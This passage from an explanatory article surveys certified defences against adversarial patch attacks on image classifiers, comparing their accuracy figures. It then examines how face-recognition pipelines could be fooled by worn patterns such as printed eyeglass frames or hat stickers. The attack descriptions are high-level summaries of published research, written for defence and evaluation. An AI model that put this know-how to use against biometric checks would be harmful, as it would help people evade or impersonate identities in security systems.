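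### Three defences with small receptive fields

Clipped BagNet, introduced in 2020, limits a BagNet's scores by passing each score u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. A score of 60 becomes 0.96 and a score of 600 becomes 1.00, so an attacker gains almost nothing from extreme values. Because these scores can be negative, the test is slightly different. The correct category's lead, summed across the positions outside the patch's reach, must exceed 2k.

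*PatchGuard* removes suspicious evidence instead of limiting it. For each category, it slides a window over the local scores and deletes the window with the most evidence for that category. The window is as large as the area a patch can affect. If a patch adds false evidence for "toaster", the defence deletes either the window containing that evidence or another with at least as much evidence for "toaster", so the remaining total cannot exceed the evidence outside the patch.

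A patch can erase some of the evidence for the correct category, and the defence can then delete the window with the strongest remaining evidence for it. Xiang and colleagues certify an image if the correct category would still score highest after both losses, wherever the patch was.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, introduced BagCert, which trains a network with small receptive fields to win by a large margin. Each local score is 0 or 1. They also improved the test. The 2k rule assumes that the correct category loses k full points under the patch, even if it had fewer to lose. Their version requires, for every possible location of the patch, that

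total lead over the positions out of reach > number of positions within reach

In the earlier example with 16 scores within reach, the total lead was 25 points, short of the 32 that the 2k rule requires. If the correct category leads by 4 points in those 16 positions, it leads by 21 in the other 84, which is more than 16, so the image passes for that location. On ImageNet, the better test raised BagCert's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% without any change to the network.

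Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence labels correctly and for which the proof holds. Clean accuracy is the ordinary kind, on images without a patch. The patches cover 2% of each ImageNet image and 2.4% of each CIFAR-10 image. (Metzen and Yatsura show their clean accuracy on ImageNet only in a graph.)

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
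|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| BagCert | – | 22.9% | 86% | 60% |

PatchGuard did much better on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, with 95.0% clean and 86.7% certified accuracy against 2% patches. On the full ImageNet, small receptive fields greatly reduce clean accuracy. PatchGuard's is more than 25 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50 or vision transformer, which can reach over 80%.

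### Covering the patch

Later defences avoid that drawback by covering parts of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier, including one that uses arrangement well. Its masks are large and numerous enough that any patch of the allowed size fits completely under at least one of them.

The defence first classifies a copy of the image under each mask. If all the copies get the same answer, it accepts that answer. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority answer and adds every possible second mask in turn. It accepts a minority answer if the answer stays the same under every second mask.

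The proof applies to an image if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the first masks covers it completely. The result is identical to the original image under that mask, so the network labels it correctly under every second mask. A wrong label cannot stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label.

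The drawback of many strong defences is that they need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network, according to *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). PatchCURE runs the early layers once, with small receptive fields, and repeats only the later layers with different parts of the feature maps masked. The number of layers in each group determines the balance between speed and accuracy.

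By 2025, research had largely moved to masking. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends masking to images with several labels and calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single labels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher certified accuracy with only one round of masking, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to images that already contain a patch. The table gives results for vision transformers on ImageNet, again with 2% patches.

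| Defence | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

CertMask's figure is hard to accept as a guarantee. Its masks cover every possible patch a fixed number of times, for example 6. When the answers for the masked copies disagree, the defence picks a label that appears exactly 6 times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose there are 36 masked copies and the patch makes 26 of them give the same wrong label. The correct label appears 10 times, so the defence picks the wrong one. If the patch had fooled 30 copies, the correct label would have appeared exactly 6 times and the defence would have picked it.

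MRCert's certified accuracy is lower because it attempts the harder task of certifying images that may already contain a patch. A certificate for a clean test image guarantees that the defence would recover from a patch, but in use there is no way to know whether a patch is already present. Zhou and colleagues prove that if earlier masking defences can certify an image, they can never certify a patched version whose label has changed. Those defences require all the labels to agree, but the copy in which a mask covers the patch gets the original label, not the patched image's label. MRCert uses up to four masks at once to get around this.

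Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images. With patches 32 pixels wide, an undefended transformer misclassified every image. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% of them but certified none, while MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified 24.8%. A weaker guarantee, that the defence will detect a patch, can be given for more images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports this guarantee for 70.1% of images with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet, against patches covering 2% of the image.

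All of these guarantees hold only for patches up to a set size, and usually for only one patch. PatchCURE cannot certify any 224-pixel image against two patches that are each 48 pixels wide or larger.

### Where a face-recognition system could fail

A deployed face-recognition system usually has several components. A detector first finds the face. A second program locates landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, scales and shifts the picture to move them to standard positions. A network computes an embedding of the aligned face, and the system reports a match if the cosine similarity between this embedding and a stored one exceeds a threshold.

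A rearranged face could fail at any of these stages. The detector may reject it, depending on its training. Alignment tests the arrangement more directly, because no rotation, scaling or shift can restore a face whose mouth and one eye have been swapped.

Suppose the standard positions, measured from the nose, are (−3, 2) and (3, 2) for the eyes and (0, −4) for the mouth. If the mouth and the eye on the right trade places, the best least-squares fit shrinks the face to a fourteenth of its size and turns it upside down, yet 99.5% of the squared distance from the standard layout remains. A system that checked the quality of the fit would reject this face. But a landmark program trained only on normal faces might mark an eye where the mouth now is. Alignment would then succeed, and the decision would depend on the embedding and the threshold.

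A pattern on glasses or a hat can leave the facial landmarks in place, so it can pass detection and alignment and still affect the embedding. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed this with printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade recognition or pass as someone else. A comparison of attacks by Casper, Nadeau and colleagues lists the eyeglass attack as working in the physical world, for a chosen target and on networks other than the one it was designed for, but not for every wearer. A later attack, AdvHat, used a sticker on a hat against ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method.

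Aligning a face doesn't protect a network from changes that don't move the landmarks. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) tested networks that judge traits such as age from aligned photographs. Faint changes across the whole image could reverse the answer for most faces on some traits, such as "young", but for no faces on others, such as "wavy hair".

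A pattern that someone wears may work less well than tests on digital images suggest, because printing, lighting and camera angle all weaken it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues printed ten of their strongest patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The network's confidence in the false label varied widely but averaged 31%, more than half its average for the digital versions. Zhou and colleagues' more recent attack, which left the undefended transformer with no correct answers, was entirely digital. Both experiments used objects, so neither gives a success rate for faces.

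The certificate for labels can be adapted to embeddings. Suppose a face's embedding is the average of 100 local vectors, each of length 1, and a pattern affects 9 of them. The pattern can move the average by at most 2 × 9/100 = 0.18. If the average has length 0.8, this can turn it by at most 13 degrees. A similarity of 0.80 to the stored embedding could then fall to 0.64 or rise to 0.91, so a threshold of 0.60 would still accept the wearer.

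In a face network with wide receptive fields, however, eyeglass frames could affect every position, so this limit would give no protection. Masking the frames would also hide parts of the eyes and eyebrows, the features that mattered most to Zhang and colleagues' face-trained network.
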